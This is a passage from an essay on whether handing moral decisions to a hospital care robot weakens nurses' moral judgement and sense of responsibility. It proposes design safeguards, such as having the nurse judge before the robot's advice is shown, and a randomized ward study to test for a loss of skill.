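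It is uncertain how far this applies to moral judgement. Doctors look for adenomas only at work, but the nurse also has to decide whether to tell her sister an unwelcome truth or report a colleague who drinks. She would therefore keep some practice whatever the robot did. A moral adviser can also give her reasons that she could use again with another patient, whereas a mark on a screen gives a doctor no reasons.

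But a decline in moral skill would be harder to detect, because hospitals can count adenomas but keep no record of when staff accept a frightened patient's refusal too soon. Cave and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which people have left so many moral decisions to machines that they no longer know what it would mean for the machines to fail.

### Feeling responsible

The nurse might keep her skill and still regard refusals as the robot's responsibility. Cave and colleagues expect that as machines seem more like agents, people will be more tempted to hold them responsible and will feel "off the hook" themselves. Formosa and Ryan cite research suggesting that people already treat robots as morally responsible when they clearly are not, which can shift blame away from the robots' developers and owners.

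Advice alone may not have this effect. Leib and colleagues' participants mostly held themselves responsible for their die-roll reports even when an AI had advised them, but they entered the number themselves. A nurse who is in another room when the robot accepts a refusal has done nothing she could feel guilty about. Köbis and colleagues found more cheating among people who delegated, which is what one would expect if they felt less responsible. But this is evidence about their behaviour, and some may have felt just as guilty as people who lied in person.

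Feeling less guilty is not always a moral loss. A nurse's guilt over a death she could not have prevented helps nobody. It matters more whether she checks the robot's decisions, reports its mistakes and speaks to the family when something goes wrong.

Some philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine makes some decisions on its own and nobody is fully responsible for the results. Formosa and Ryan reply that laws and conventions can fill this gap. They mention a proposal that everyone who uses a driverless car should pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the risks to others. They compare owners of such machines to dog owners, who can be responsible for what a dog does without controlling its every move.

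Insurance would compensate the injured, but it would not make anyone ask what they had done wrong, and Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that some people would still want to see an individual punished. The comparison with dogs is more useful for improving conduct, because an owner who must answer for a bite has a reason to hold the lead. A hospital could similarly name one nurse on each shift to answer for the refusals the robot accepts. She would need time to review them and the authority to overrule the robot. If she has to approve sixty decisions in the last ten minutes of a shift, she will approve them unread, and the hospital will have someone to blame without having protected patients.

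### Ways to keep people in practice

Few people think that advice from friends, clergy, professional codes and ethics committees has ruined anyone's moral judgement, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who objects to all moral advice from machines. But machines are much easier to consult often. A committee may meet once a month, and friends get tired of being asked, whereas a chatbot will help with every awkward message at any hour. A nurse who consults a machine instead of a colleague also deprives the colleague of some practice in moral judgement.

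Few people have to decide more than once or twice whether doctors should put a parent on a ventilator. Advice on such rare moral decisions could help them a great deal, and it would hardly weaken their skill because they have had so little practice. They would still draw on habits from ordinary life, such as listening to a relative they disagree with, so people most need to keep practising on frequent, minor decisions. The care robot does the opposite by handling ordinary refusals and leaving the rare ones to the nurse. A machine that left ordinary refusals to the nurse and helped with the rare ones would avoid much of the automation paradox, though it would save the hospital less labour.

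Formosa and Ryan recommend that people be careful about which moral tasks they hand to machines and how often. They add that people would still have plenty of other ways to practise, including their relationships, literature, video games and virtual environments where mistakes harm nobody. A simulator could give the nurse twenty refusals to handle in an afternoon and tell her how she had done. But she would know that each scene contained a moral problem, whereas on a busy ward she has to notice the problem before she can think about it.

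Designers could also have the machine withhold its answer until the user has made a judgment. For example, if a patient refused his tablets, the nurse would record what she would do and why before the robot showed its recommendation. If they differed, she would decide whether to change her mind. She would get practice on every case, and the record would soon show if she tended to give in to the robot too quickly. An adviser that asked questions would also make her think, but it would not necessarily reveal that tendency.

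This design takes more time, and a nurse who knows that the robot's answer will follow may enter the first thing that comes to mind. To discourage this, the hospital could have the robot give no answer in a random tenth of low-risk cases. The nurse's decision would stand, and a colleague would review it later. The reviews would also give her feedback from someone other than the robot. If the robot tends, for example, to give up too soon on patients who speak little English, a nurse who learns only from its corrections will learn to do the same.

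### How to test for a loss of skill

A hospital group could randomly assign wards to three arrangements. On some, the robot would deal with refusals, on others it would wait for the nurse's judgement, and on the rest nurses would work without it. The wards would need similar numbers of patients per nurse, to avoid the doubt about workload in the colonoscopy study. Because skills may fade slowly, the researchers would have to follow the nurses for perhaps two years, testing them at the start and every six months, always with the robot switched off.

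Written dilemmas would be a poor test, because nurses would know there was something to judge. The researchers could instead ask nurses to agree in advance that a few of their patients would be actors. Some actors would refuse treatment for reasons they had thought through, and others would hide that they were afraid or that a relative was pressuring them. Experienced nurses and ethicists would assess recordings without knowing which ward they came from, and the researchers would count only the cases on which these judges agreed.

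The study would need about 770 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct judgements from 80% to 74%, which is about the size of the fall in the colonoscopy study. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same nurse tend to be similar.

The researchers should analyse newly qualified and experienced nurses separately. If only the new nurses on robot wards did badly, the robot would have kept them from learning. A decline among experienced nurses would suggest that they had lost skill or become less attentive. Retesting the experienced nurses after a few weeks without the robot would help to distinguish these two causes, since attention should recover faster than skill.

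To measure responsibility, the researchers could insert a harmless error into the robot's notes and see whether the nurse corrected it, reported it and told the patient. If nurses on robot wards did as well with the actors as other nurses but did nothing about the error, they would have kept their skill but stopped taking responsibility for the robot's decisions.
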